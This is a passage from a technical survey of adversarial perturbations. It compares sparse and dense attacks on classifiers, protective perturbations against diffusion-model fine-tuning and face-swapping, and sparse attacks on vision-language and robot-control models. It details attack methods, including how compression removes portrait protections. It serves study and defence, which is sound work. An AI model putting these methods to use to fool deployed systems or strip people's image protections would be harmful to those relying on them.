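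Kuvshinova and colleagues' truncated attack ranks the entries before the last part of each round, and recomputes the pattern after every cut. Under an L∞ limit, that last part gives every remaining entry the same magnitude. Truncating the finished dense patterns by size therefore could not have produced these sparse ones, because no entries would be larger than the rest.

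## Attacks that are forbidden large changes

If an attack needs its largest changes, it should fail when large changes are forbidden. Shirian and colleagues tested this on attacks with an L1 limit, which normally rely on a few large changes.

### Why an L1 limit favours a few large changes

An L1 limit caps the total change. To first order, each unit of change to a coordinate raises the loss by the size of that coordinate's gradient, so the loss rises most when all the change goes to the coordinate with the steepest gradient. With the earlier gradient (6, −5, 4, 2, 0) and an L1 limit of 0.17, changing only the first coordinate raises the loss by an estimated 1.02 to first order. The L2 step (0.06, −0.05, 0.04, 0.02, 0) has the same L1 size but raises the loss by only an estimated 0.81.

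The range of valid colours limits how much each coordinate can change, so an attack must spread a large budget over several coordinates. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, prove that the best first-order step pushes the coordinate with the steepest gradient to the limit of its range, then the next steepest, until the budget runs out. For random images of roughly CIFAR-10's size and a budget of 12, this changes about 25 coordinates on average.

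A cap on how far each coordinate can move makes the attack spread its budget over more coordinates. Using a budget B under a cap c takes at least B/c coordinates. With a budget of 20 and a cap of 4 levels out of 255, the attack needs at least 1,275 coordinates, or 0.8% of the 150,528 in an ImageNet image. Without the cap, about 40 would be enough, since a mid-grey coordinate can move by half the range. If the gradient entries are normally distributed, the 1,275 largest in magnitude are on average about 76% as large as the 40 largest (63% for Laplace entries). The cap should therefore reduce the attack's first-order strength by only about a quarter to a third, so an attack with strength to spare can still succeed.

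### Three attacks and a new projection

Shirian and colleagues added a cap to three existing attacks:

- **SLIDE** comes from Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, who wanted to avoid the slow progress of changing one coordinate per step. In the version tested here, each step moves the 1% of coordinates with the largest gradients by equal amounts.
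- **APGD-L1**, by Croce and Hein, starts by moving a fifth of the coordinates at each step. It then adjusts that number to match the sparsity of the best perturbation it has found.
- **FMN-L1** comes from Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. It looks for the smallest perturbation that works, lowering its budget when the image fools the model and raising it when the image does not.

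The capped versions keep each attack's objective and update rule but change the projection. After each step, they replace the proposed perturbation v with the nearest one that stays within the budget, the cap and the valid colours:

zᵢ = clip(sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0), ℓᵢ, uᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ = max(−c, −xᵢ) and uᵢ = min(c, 1 − xᵢ) are the lowest and highest changes allowed at coordinate i. The number λ shrinks every entry by the same amount before clipping. It is zero if the clipped perturbation already fits the budget. Otherwise, a bisection search finds the λ that makes the total exactly B.

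Take five mid-grey coordinates, v = (0.50, −0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0), a budget of 0.70 and a cap of 0.25:

| Method | λ | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project without a cap | 0.10 | (0.40, −0.20, 0.10, 0, 0) | 0.70 |
| Project without a cap, then clip | 0.10 | (0.25, −0.20, 0.10, 0, 0) | 0.55 |
| Project with the cap | 0.05 | (0.25, −0.25, 0.15, 0.05, 0) | 0.70 |

Clipping afterwards leaves 0.15 of the budget unused, while the joint projection uses it on other coordinates. Croce and Hein had found a similar problem in older L1 attacks, which projected onto the budget and then clipped to valid colours. Doing both at once made the attacks stronger in almost every case.

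Shirian and colleagues measure concentration by the top-mass share, which is the fraction of the L1 total in the largest 1% or 5% of coordinates, and by effective support, ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂². Effective support equals n for a perturbation made of n equal changes and is smaller if the n changes are unequal. In the example, the cap raises effective support from 2.3 to 3.3 coordinates and lowers the largest coordinate's share from 57% to 36%.

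### How tight the cap can be

In the main experiment, Shirian and colleagues ran the three attacks on six standard models, for 18 settings in total. The models were a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28-10 for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer for ImageNet. Any wrong class counted as success. The budget was 4 on the CIFAR images and 20 on ImageNet, enough to turn 4 or 20 coordinates from black to white. They tried caps of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 levels, and chose the smallest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success.

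All 18 settings met this standard with a cap of 32 levels or less. At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the median peak change fell by 80% and effective support nearly tripled. The 97% partly reflects the procedure, which only accepts caps that keep at least 95%. The tightness of the caps is more informative. The median cap was 8 levels, and it would rise to 32 if the attacks had to keep 99% of their success.

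The settings varied a good deal, as two of them illustrate:

| | SLIDE, CIFAR-10, WideResNet | APGD-L1, ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen cap | 32 levels | 4 levels |
| Success without a cap | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Success with the cap | 88.1% | 85.0% |
| Fall in median peak change | 48% | 97% |
| Rise in median effective support | 31% | 743% |

Image size probably explains part of the difference. Under a cap of 4 levels, an attack has to change at least 8% of the coordinates to use the full budget on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.8% on ImageNet, so the CIFAR-10 attack has to include less sensitive coordinates. The choice of attack also matters, since APGD-L1 needed a cap of only 8 levels on the same CIFAR-10 model.

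Doubling the budget allowed a tighter cap in 10 of the 18 settings and never required a looser one. We would expect this if a larger budget gives the attack more strength to spare.

In some settings the cap increased success. On the ImageNet transformer, APGD-L1 fooled the model on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32 levels. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many that worked. Some of the retention figures are therefore too high. At the chosen cap of 4 levels, the attack succeeded on 67.3% of images, which is 106% of the uncapped success rate but only 85% of the best rate.

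More searching reduced a similar gap on ResNet-50. A cap of 64 levels raised the success rate of APGD-L1 by 4 percentage points with one run and by 2 points with five runs. On CIFAR-10, running stronger versions of APGD-L1 and FMN-L1 with and without the cap still gave retention of about 96%, so weak uncapped attacks do not explain the result there.

### The same total, spread more widely

A capped perturbation could look less concentrated simply because it uses less of its budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues measured the L1 size of each successful capped perturbation and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that size as its budget. The table gives medians for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with the uncapped value first:

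| Images and attack | Largest change (levels) | Effective support (coordinates) | Share held by largest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, APGD-L1 | 78 → 16 | 37 → 90 | 73% → 48% |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 73 → 32 | 38 → 55 | 74% → 67% |
| ImageNet, APGD-L1 | 117 → 4 | 215 → 1,770 | down 11 points |
| ImageNet, SLIDE | 39 → 8 | 502 → 981 | 96% → 93% |

The capped attacks spread the same total over more coordinates, but their perturbations were still sparse. The largest 5% of coordinates held 99% of the total for APGD-L1 on CIFAR-10 and practically all of it for SLIDE on both datasets. Keeping only those coordinates would therefore remove almost none of the perturbation.

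APGD-L1 also stayed about as concentrated as the cap allowed. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16 levels, the 1% of coordinates with the largest changes could hold at most 49% of a fully used budget, and they held 48%. These attacks therefore do not need large changes, but the experiment does not test whether they need a small set of sensitive coordinates.

The capped perturbations were probably also harder to see. For APGD-L1 on ImageNet, the cap of 4 levels reduced two learned measures of visual difference, LPIPS and DISTS, by 68% and 62%.

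### Models that have learned to resist small changes

Results were more varied on adversarially trained models. The table gives the tightest cap that kept 95% of the uncapped success:

| Training | APGD-L1 | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, against L1 attacks | 32 levels | 64 levels |
| CIFAR-10, against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks | 64 levels | 64 levels |
| CIFAR-10, against L∞ attacks | none tested | 64 levels |
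| ImageNet, against L∞ attacks | none tested | 4 levels |

On the two models trained only against L∞ attacks, APGD-L1 lost more than 5% of its success even with a cap of 64 levels. SLIDE's cap of 4 levels on ImageNet is weak evidence of an exception, because SLIDE had little success to lose on this model. Without a cap, it succeeded on only 6.0% of images, compared with 20.8% for APGD-L1.

It makes sense that large changes matter more for these two models. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the source of both, describes training against L∞ attacks of 4 or 8 levels. A cap of that size would limit the attacker to the kind of perturbations covered in training.

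Tramèr and Boneh analyse a simple task in which this trade-off is unavoidable. One input is usually +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while many other inputs each differ only slightly between the classes. A model can resist small changes to every input by relying on the first input, but an attacker can then fool it by changing that input by 2. Their CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ attacks of 4 levels classified 71.0% of images correctly under such attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between an L∞ and an L1 attack for each image.

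Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, also compare capped and uncapped attacks on robust models. On a CIFAR-10 model, APGD-L1 succeeded on 84.0% of images with a budget of 12 and no cap, but on only 32.6% with caps averaging about 12 levels. They warn that this does not isolate the cap's effect, because the two attacks had different budgets. However, the capped attack had about four times the budget of the uncapped one, so a lack of budget cannot explain its lower success. On an ImageNet model, the capped attack succeeded more often (69.0% against 44.5%), but its budget was dozens of times larger.

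### Clipping a finished perturbation

The capped attacks choose their changes knowing that large ones are forbidden. Shirian and colleagues compared this with running the uncapped attack to the end and then clipping every change to the cap. They used 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, the standard ResNet-18, a budget of 4 and a cap of 16 levels:

| Attack | Success after clipping | Success when recomputed under the cap | Difference |
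|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 46.7% | 92.2% | 45.5 points |
| FMN-L1 | 3.8% | 91.9% | 88.1 points |

FMN-L1 succeeds on more than 90% of images without large changes when it can choose its other changes to compensate. We would have wrongly concluded from clipping alone that it needs large changes.

FMN-L1 probably suffers more from clipping than APGD-L1 because its minimal perturbations have almost no strength to spare.

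The same happens in the five-coordinate example if the model is linear with a margin of 2.3 and each unit of change in the five coordinates lowers the margin by 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points respectively. The uncapped perturbation lowers the margin by 2.8 points and succeeds. Clipping reduces this to 2.05 points, so the attack fails, but the perturbation from the joint projection lowers the margin by 2.35 points and succeeds under the same cap.

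Recomputing can choose better values than clipping, and it can also use the budget that clipping leaves unused. The experiment does not separate these two advantages. Rerunning the capped attack with the same total change as the clipped one would show how much of the 88 points comes from the extra budget.

In either case, if editing a finished perturbation makes the attack fail, this shows only that the remaining changes were too weak as they stood. Another attack might still succeed without the removed part. The same is true of the small changes that truncation deletes. If the model still fails after truncation, however, the deleted changes were unnecessary for fooling it on that image, and this can be established without recomputing the attack.

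## Sparse perturbations against generative models

Damage to a generated image or text is a matter of degree, unlike a classifier's answer, which is either right or wrong. A model that learns from a protected portrait might produce a slightly worse likeness, a stranger's face or no face at all. To plot success against the retained fraction, an experimenter has to choose a measure of damage and a threshold for success, and these choices can greatly change the fraction needed for success.

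Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPIN*, compute a dense perturbation to stop people from editing a photograph with text instructions. They measure the damage to edits in two ways. First, they apply the same instruction to the original and the protected photograph and score how similar the two edits look. Second, they use two vision-language models to judge whether the edit of the protected photograph failed to follow the instruction or was badly degraded. The share of edits that fail in either way works like an attack success rate. With instructions not used to compute the perturbation, it was 85% for one editing model and 91% for the other.

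### The first attacks on autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers called the latent representation, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that list. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent number, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a random sample drawn from the distribution they define.

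Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to make an autoencoder turn one picture into another. Direct attacks on the output only blurred the output, so they changed the input until its latent representation resembled the target picture's, with a penalty C on the size of the perturbation.

An attack on an autoencoder has no value of C at which it only just succeeds, so Tabacof and colleagues tried 100 values for each of 25 pairs of pictures. The reconstruction approached the target almost in proportion to the size of the perturbation, then levelled off once the latent representations matched. In attacks on classifiers, the probability of the wrong class jumped suddenly, but the scores used to compute it followed a nearly straight line.

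So truncation should weaken an attack on an autoencoder gradually, and a sharp threshold would appear only once someone defines how much damage counts as success. In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) judged success automatically by training a classifier on the latent representation and checking whether it predicted the attacker's chosen class. They also found that attacking the output directly worked very well, which Tabacof and colleagues had not found.

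*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes an early pixel-limited attack on an autoencoder. On small CIFAR-10 images, changing one pixel had little effect. Changing 100 pixels, about 9.7% of the image, damaged the output clearly more than random changes to 100 randomly chosen pixels. These results are averages over only 20 images, and the attack chose its pixels as it ran instead of sparsifying a dense perturbation.

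### What truncation would probably do

No one seems to have published an experiment that zeroes the smallest entries of a finished perturbation aimed at an autoencoder, a diffusion model or a vision-language model. A linear approximation gives a rough estimate of the effect.

A small perturbation δ changes an autoencoder's output by about Jδ, where J is its Jacobian. If we measure damage as the squared distance from the model's original output, the damage has its minimum, zero, at the original image. Its gradient there is also zero, so we can't use a first-order estimate of the damage to choose a perturbation. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* explains that the best L2 perturbation is the one that J amplifies most.

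When that perturbation is truncated, the share of the output change that survives along its original direction equals the retained entries' share of the perturbation's squared size. If the entries are normally distributed, the largest 10% preserve 44% of the change, the same share as for an L2 step against a classifier. But the squared distance may fall to 19% of its original value, because 0.44² is 0.19. Both figures are minimums, since the truncated perturbation may also move the output in new directions. An experimenter could therefore report either figure for the same truncated perturbation, depending on whether they measure distance or squared distance.

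Most protective perturbations would suit this test poorly because they come from PGD under an L∞ limit, which caps each entry. Tabacof and colleagues' perturbations would be more suitable because their attack penalises overall size instead.

### Why protective perturbations target the encoder

Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, generate images in the latent space of a VAE. A second network, the denoiser, learns to turn random noise into a plausible latent representation that fits a text prompt, and the VAE's decoder converts that representation into an image. Editing a photograph, or fine-tuning the model on photographs of a particular person, usually requires encoding the photographs with the VAE's encoder first.

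*Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks on both the encoder and the denoiser. In one study it covers, attacking the denoiser directly in latent space was ineffective even with a larger perturbation budget, and the researchers concluded that the encoder was the weak point.

Two later papers support this view. In *CAT* (2025), all nine protection methods compared at a limit of 16 levels out of 255 moved the latent representation further than random noise with the same limit did. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) replaces Stable Diffusion's VAE with a more robust one and shows examples in which editing works again on protected images.

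Whether a protective perturbation can be weakened without protecting less depends on whether the image is edited or used for fine-tuning. In *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization* (2023), damage to edited images kept growing as the L∞ limit rose. Damage to models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small layers added to the original network, stopped growing at about 8 levels. A perturbation well above that limit could probably lose some of its entries and still protect as well against LoRA, but it would probably do less damage to edited images.

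### SEAL: protecting a portrait by changing 5% of its pixels

*Location Matters* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAL, a sparse protection for portraits. SEAL maximises the total variance that the encoder assigns to the latent numbers. Fine-tuning learns from these numbers, so the aim is to make them too uncertain to convey the person's identity.

Because SEAL needs only the encoder, protecting four photographs takes just about 70 seconds and 9 GB of GPU memory. Anti-DreamBooth, an older method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model while computing the perturbation, takes 420 seconds and 17 GB.

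SEAL uses the learned mask from Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD to choose which pixels to change. In an image of 512 by 512 pixels, 5% is 13,107 pixels. The three colour values of each chosen pixel can each change by up to 0.05, or about 13 levels. A penalty discourages dense clusters of changes around the eyes, nose and mouth, where people would notice them.

Yang and colleagues tested SEAL on 50 people from each of two face datasets, CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2, with four photographs per person. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected photographs with DreamBooth, so that the made-up word "sks" stood for the person, then generated 32 images per prompt.

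They measured identity similarity by comparing the generated faces with real photographs of the person using a face-recognition network. A value near 0 means that the faces do not resemble the person. They also counted the images in which a detector found no face. For the prompt "a photo of sks person", the results were:

| Protection | Identity similarity, CelebA-HQ | Identity similarity, VGGFace2 | No face found, CelebA-HQ | No face found, VGGFace2 |
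|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0% | 1% |
| Anti-DreamBooth (dense) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 40% | 32% |
| Mist (dense) | 0.24 | 0.22 | 5% | 12% |
| SEAL (5% of pixels) | 0.08 | 0.11 | 93% | 93% |

All three methods had the same limit on each pixel change, so SEAL did more damage with far less total change. Its advantage was smaller for other prompts. For example, when the prompt asked for a close-up, identity similarity on VGGFace2 was 0.15 for SEAL and 0.13 for Mist.

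Sparsity itself probably did not make SEAL stronger, because the methods also have different objectives. When Yang and colleagues kept the 5% limit but replaced the objective with two other functions of the latent variance, similarity on CelebA-HQ rose from 0.07 to 0.25 with one and 0.37 with the other. They do not report results for a dense perturbation with SEAL's own objective, which would be the right comparison.

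### How many pixels SEAL needs

To save computation, Yang and colleagues varied the number of changed pixels on only ten people from CelebA-HQ:

| Pixels changed | Identity similarity | No face found |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.62 | 16% |
| 3% | 0.33 | 61% |
| 4% | 0.28 | 73% |
| 5% | 0.07 | 97% |
| 8% | 0.08 | 85% |
| 10% | 0.00 | 100% |

The required fraction of pixels depends on how low similarity must fall for protection to count as successful. Getting similarity below 0.5 takes 3% of pixels, below 0.3 takes 4%, and below 0.1 takes 5%.

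Similarity dropped from 0.28 to 0.07 between 4% and 5%, which Yang and colleagues describe as a phase transition. The evidence for a sharp transition there is weak, because similarity fell by more between 2% and 3%, and the detector found more faces at 8% than at 5%.

The value of 0.07 also seems to rest on very few faces. With 32 images for each of ten people, a 97% detection failure rate leaves about ten faces to compare. If the average counted undetected faces as zero, it could be at most 0.03. The more reliable finding is that protection improved greatly somewhere between 2% and 5%.

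The choice of pixels made a very large difference in SEAL. With a random 5% of pixels, identity similarity was 0.68, almost the same as without protection. Random pixels were much more effective in *LP-BFGS attack*, which targeted a classifier. There, 1,000 random pixels worked almost as well as the 1,000 highest-ranked. The two attacks differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to the type of model.

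SEAL also needs to change a larger fraction of the image than most attacks on classifiers. With a similar limit of 10 levels per change, GreedyFool typically changed about 0.25% of an ImageNet image, a twentieth of SEAL's fraction. GreedyFool only has to push one class score above another, whereas SEAL has to stop a model from learning a face over 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. A harder goal can increase the fraction needed against a classifier too. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack needed a fraction similar to SEAL's when it had to produce the least likely class.

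SEAL chooses its pixels and their values together, so these fractions do not apply to truncating a dense perturbation such as Mist's. Truncating SEAL's own perturbation by size would not be very informative either, because its changes differ little in size. Its update step is five times the limit on each change, so a single update moves the change in a colour value to +0.05 or −0.05.

SEAL's protection transferred well to some models but not others. Perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 2.1 reduced identity similarity to 0.03 on version 1.5, but only to 0.56 on SDXL, which has a retrained encoder. SEAL has no effect on personalisation methods that do not pass the photograph through a VAE, such as IP-Adapter FaceID.

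### SRAP: removing patterns instead of pixels

A face-swapping model takes the identity from a source photograph and puts it on a face in another image. *SRAP* (Cho, Ko and Kang, 2026) protects the source photograph with a perturbation that changes how an identity encoder and a VAE encoder represent it. The method uses singular value decomposition to remove parts of the perturbation so that it is less visible.

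For each colour channel, this method writes the perturbation as a sum of components ordered by strength, each a vertical profile multiplied by a horizontal one. A set of horizontal stripes covering the whole image needs only one component, while isolated dots in different rows and columns need one each. Keeping the strongest components therefore preserves broad structure across many pixels, rather than producing a perturbation that changes only a few.

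Cho and colleagues first measured how concentrated a dense PGD perturbation was on ten CelebA-HQ images:

| Components kept, out of 512 | Share of the sum of squares |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% |
| 20 | 58.5% |
| 50 | 83.2% |
| 100 | 94.2% |

In a matrix of this size filled with independent random numbers, the strongest 50 components would hold only about 31% of the sum of squares. PGD perturbations therefore have a lot of large-scale structure, even when nearly all their entries have the same magnitude.

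This share describes the perturbation's size rather than the protection it gives. To test protection, Cho and colleagues removed the weaker components after every PGD step, so later steps could compensate. Protection improved quickly with the number of components kept and levelled off at around 50. They did not report a test that removed components only once, from a finished perturbation.

Their full method, SRAP, keeps 50 components and then limits the changes to the 30% of pixels to which the identity encoder is most sensitive. This second step can add weaker components back. They tested SRAP on SimSwap, a face-swapping model, using 100 pairs of photographs from each of two datasets and a limit of 12 levels. On CelebA-HQ, identity similarity between the source photograph and the swapped face fell from 0.58 to 0.08. FaceShield, an earlier protection against deepfakes, reduced it further,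 to −0.08, but SRAP changed the photograph less visibly.

Cho and colleagues also compared SRAP with four protections designed for diffusion models, and all four left similarity at about 0.55. This result is weak evidence against dense perturbations, because those four methods did not target SimSwap's identity encoder. The researchers also measured how much the output image changed, but they warn that this score alone cannot establish protection, since any degradation of the image would affect it.

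### Sparse attacks on vision-language models

CLIP, a model that many vision-language systems build on, has one encoder for images and another for text. It classifies an image by finding the label whose text representation is closest to the image's. Other systems connect an image encoder like CLIP's to a language model, which can then describe the image or answer questions about it.

Changing a handful of pixels can make such a classifier fail. In *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (2024), a 4-by-4 patch covering less than 0.02% of the image fooled ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, 99% of the time when any wrong label counted as success.

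In *XSPA*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether the damage extends to generated text. They changed only the pixels on two thin diagonal lines forming an X, which cover 1,532 pixels, or 1.04% of the image. Each colour value could change by up to a quarter of its range. They computed the perturbation on a CLIP model and then gave the altered image to other systems.

Accuracy on four CLIP-type classifiers fell from between 93% and 98% to between 30% and 64%. For captions and answers to questions, GPT-4 scored how well the text matched the image, and the results varied much more:

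| Model | Captions, before → after | Answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 → 11.6 | 45.0 → 14.3 |
| BLIP-2 with a ViT-L encoder | 75.1 → 21.9 | 63.0 → 18.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 → 44.2 | 64.0 → 48.9 |
| BLIP-2 with EVA-CLIP | 75.0 → 59.0 | 54.0 → 19.8 |

Scores like these depend on which model is the judge. On a sample of 60 captions, scores from GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of only 0.58, so Hu and colleagues treat the caption scores as secondary evidence. The two judges did, however, agree on 93% of the answers to questions.

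The choice of goal mattered even more. The sparse changes could spoil a description but could not control its content. In a test on 214 images, the attack produced a specific wrong object in 83% of cases on the CLIP model used to compute the perturbation, but never in BLIP-2's captions. LLaVA-1.6 gave at least one of the intended wrong answers for only 4% of the images.

Hu and colleagues also tested how much pixel location matters. They kept the number of pixels, the limit and the number of steps the same, but replaced the X with the pixels that had the largest gradients in the original image. The targeted success rate on CLIP rose from 83.4% to 94.4%. The X does not depend on the image's content, so its success suggests that location matters less here than it did for SEAL. This may be partly because XSPA's limit is five times SEAL's, which allows larger changes.

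Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ADVLA*, attacked OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. They pushed the representation of each camera image away from the original, either by changing the whole image or by changing only the 10% of patches that received the most attention from the image encoder. In simulation, the robot failed this often:

| Largest change (levels) | Random noise | Attack on all patches | Attack on 10% of patches |
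|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.3% | 39.2% | 39.1% |
| 4 | 25.2% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| 8 | 23.9% | 100% | 100% |

Without an attack, the robot failed on 23.5% of tasks. ADVLA takes one small sign step per level, so the 2-level version takes only two steps. Restricting those steps to certain patches is close to making a dense perturbation and then deleting the other patches from it. ADVLA is therefore the closest thing to a truncation test on this kind of model, though it ranks patches by attention instead of by the size of the changes.

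Spare strength can explain why 10% of the patches were enough at 8 levels, but it cannot explain the result at 2 levels, where the dense attack usually failed. Nearly all the useful changes may have been in the patches with the most attention. Confirming this would require running the same attack on a random 10% of patches, which Zhang and colleagues did not do. Their published algorithm also starts with random noise over the whole image, and restricting later steps to a few patches would not remove it. That noise probably had little effect, since random noise alone barely raised the failure rate.

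### Compression, blur and resizing

People often compress or resize photographs before posting them, and someone trying to defeat a protection can do so on purpose. SEAL does not survive this. Yang and colleagues processed protected VGGFace2 photographs before fine-tuning and measured identity similarity again:

| Processing | Identity similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09 |
| Light JPEG compression (quality 85) | 0.66 |
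| Slight blur | 0.67 |
| Halving the resolution and restoring it | 0.67 |
| Mild random noise | 0.13 |
| Strong random noise | 0.66 |

In the main test, unprotected photographs gave 0.67, so light compression removed nearly all the protection. Scattered changes are easy to smooth away. If halving the resolution averages each block of four pixels, a 13-level change to a single pixel shrinks to about 3 levels. Adding mild noise leaves the original changes in place, which may be why SEAL tolerates it better.

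Without the penalty on visible clusters, SEAL gave stronger protection before processing, with an identity similarity of 0.00. After JPEG compression, blur or resizing, this version had no useful advantage over the standard one, with similarities between 0.62 and 0.66.

SRAP's broad patterns held up much better under JPEG compression, which mainly discards fine detail. When Cho and colleagues kept 50 components, compression raised identity similarity by 9% of its original value, compared with 22% for ordinary PGD. With ten components, it rose by only 2%. Using percentages may exaggerate this trend, because weaker protection starts with a higher similarity, so the same increase is a smaller percentage. The direction is still consistent with Niu and colleagues' wavelet experiment on a classifier, in which fine diagonal detail alone did almost no damage.

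The two sets of results do not show that sparse protections are generally more fragile than dense ones. Yang and colleagues did not apply the same processing to the dense methods, and SRAP was tested against a different kind of model. Neither group tested purification, in which someone uses another model to remove the perturbation before using the photograph.

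## Where in the image the effective changes lie

SEAL barely worked when it changed random pixels, which suggests that a model's weakness lies in particular pixels that an attack has to find. But a random fifth of an FGSM perturbation did most of the damage of the full perturbation, so the weakness may instead extend over the whole input, where attacks on many different subsets of pixels could work.

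Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels and an attack must change 20 useful ones, which it picks at random from all the useful ones:

| | Weakness in particular pixels | Weakness spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Useful pixels in the image | 25 | 500 |
| Pixels that two successful attacks share, on average | 16 | 0.8 |
| Size of a random set that contains 20 useful pixels on average | 800 | 40 |

Two random sets of 20 pixels would share 0.4 pixels on average. If the model's weakness is spread across the image, the sets of pixels changed in successful attacks should overlap hardly more than that.

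Two gradient-based attacks may change the same pixels because the gradient is largest there, even if changing hundreds of others would also have worked. Overlap alone is therefore weak evidence that the model's weakness is specific to those pixels.

Transfer between models is also hard to interpret. A sparse perturbation should fool other models if its pixels matter because of what the image shows (a dog's eyes, for example), but not if they matter only because of one model's quirks. If the weakness is spread across the image, transfer depends less on which pixels are chosen than on whether the models respond to the same patterns.

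### Dividing the credit between pixels

The effect of deleting a pixel's change depends on which other changes remain. The Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint reward, accounts for this by averaging what each pixel's change contributes over every order in which an attacker could add the changes.

Take the earlier pair of grey pixels, whose changes raise the loss by 0.3 and 0.2 separately but by 0.7 together:

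| Order | Pixel 1 adds | Pixel 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 first | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Pixel 2 first | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.7. The interaction between the pixels is the increase in loss from changing both minus the increases from changing each alone, 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.2, which equals the curvature term in that example. If the pixels interfered with each other and together raised the loss by only 0.3, their Shapley values would be 0.2 and 0.1, and the interaction would be −0.2.

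The number of subsets doubles with every extra pixel, so researchers group pixels into blocks and estimate the averages from samples.

### Regions that make an attack cheaper

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, used Shapley values to measure how much each region of an image helps an attacker. They divided images into an 8-by-8 grid, recomputed the attack with only some regions open to change, and recorded how large the perturbation had to be. They added a border around the image so that the attack still had pixels to change when every region was closed. A region's Shapley value is the average amount by which opening it shrinks the perturbation.

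On three networks and four datasets, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and an iterated FGSM put their large changes in different places, but the regions that mattered were mostly the same for both. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the maps of regional importance scored between 0.68 and 0.76, and the maps of perturbation size between 0.47 and 0.67. Two unrelated maps with evenly distributed values would score about 0.5, so the agreement on importance is real but moderate. Each score is an average over only ten images.

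The regions with the largest changes were usually the important ones for the L2 attack, but usually not for the L∞ attack. In one portrait, the L∞ changes covered the whole picture evenly, but the important ones were concentrated on the face. This is more evidence that the size of a change is a reasonable guide to its importance only for L2 perturbations.

Wang and colleagues also divided finished L2 perturbations into components by repeatedly merging neighbouring blocks of pixels that interacted strongly. They compared the components with visual concepts by eye and reported that the two did not always match, but gave no count of matches. In one portrait, a single component covered the neck, the hair and other areas with no obvious meaning.

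Their measure of interaction subtracts the pixels' Shapley values from the value of the group. Each Shapley value already includes half of every pairwise effect involving that pixel, so these effects cancel. In the two-pixel example, the result is 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0. The exact formula therefore measures only joint effects of three or more pixels, although the approximations used to compute it may reintroduce some pairwise effects.

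The clearest result concerns adversarial training. The table gives the share of components with more than half of their pixels on the object:

| Images and training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary | 63.8% | 69.0% | 62.6% |
| Birds, adversarial | 80.8% | 78.6% | 84.9% |
| Pascal VOC, ordinary | 55.6% | 66.2% | 60.8% |
| Pascal VOC, adversarial | 90.4% | 85.7% | 89.2% |

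The percentages for ordinary training are hard to interpret because the images were cropped around the object. If the object fills 60% of a crop, components placed at random would often count as foreground. The percentages increase after adversarial training in all six comparisons, and cropping does not explain that increase.

Adversarial training also increased the share of components that mainly lowered the true class's score instead of raising the target's. On the bird images, this share rose from 58.2% to 82.8% for ResNet-50. Perhaps an attacker can add evidence for a wrong class almost anywhere in the image if the model is ordinary, but has to damage the object itself if the model is robust. This would fit the sparser gradients of adversarially trained models, which also match what people see in the image more closely, according to studies cited by Lunk and colleagues.

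### Interactions and transfer between models

An attack that depends on strong interactions between pixels may fit one model too closely to work on another. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) computed perturbations of equal L2 size on four networks and found that the perturbations with larger interactions transferred less well.

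They then penalised interactions between the cells of a 16-by-16 grid while computing L∞ attacks. The success rate rose from 37.6% to 63.0% for perturbations computed on DenseNet-201 and tested on Inception v4, and from 66.6% to 85.4% for those computed on ResNet-34 and tested on VGG-16. With a single source model, adding the penalty to PGD helped in every test. Adding it to a stronger transfer attack usually helped too, but lowered success in two cases. When the attack used three source models, the penalty slightly reduced success against DenseNet-201, from 96.8% to 94.0%, perhaps because using three models already prevents the attack from fitting any one of them too closely.

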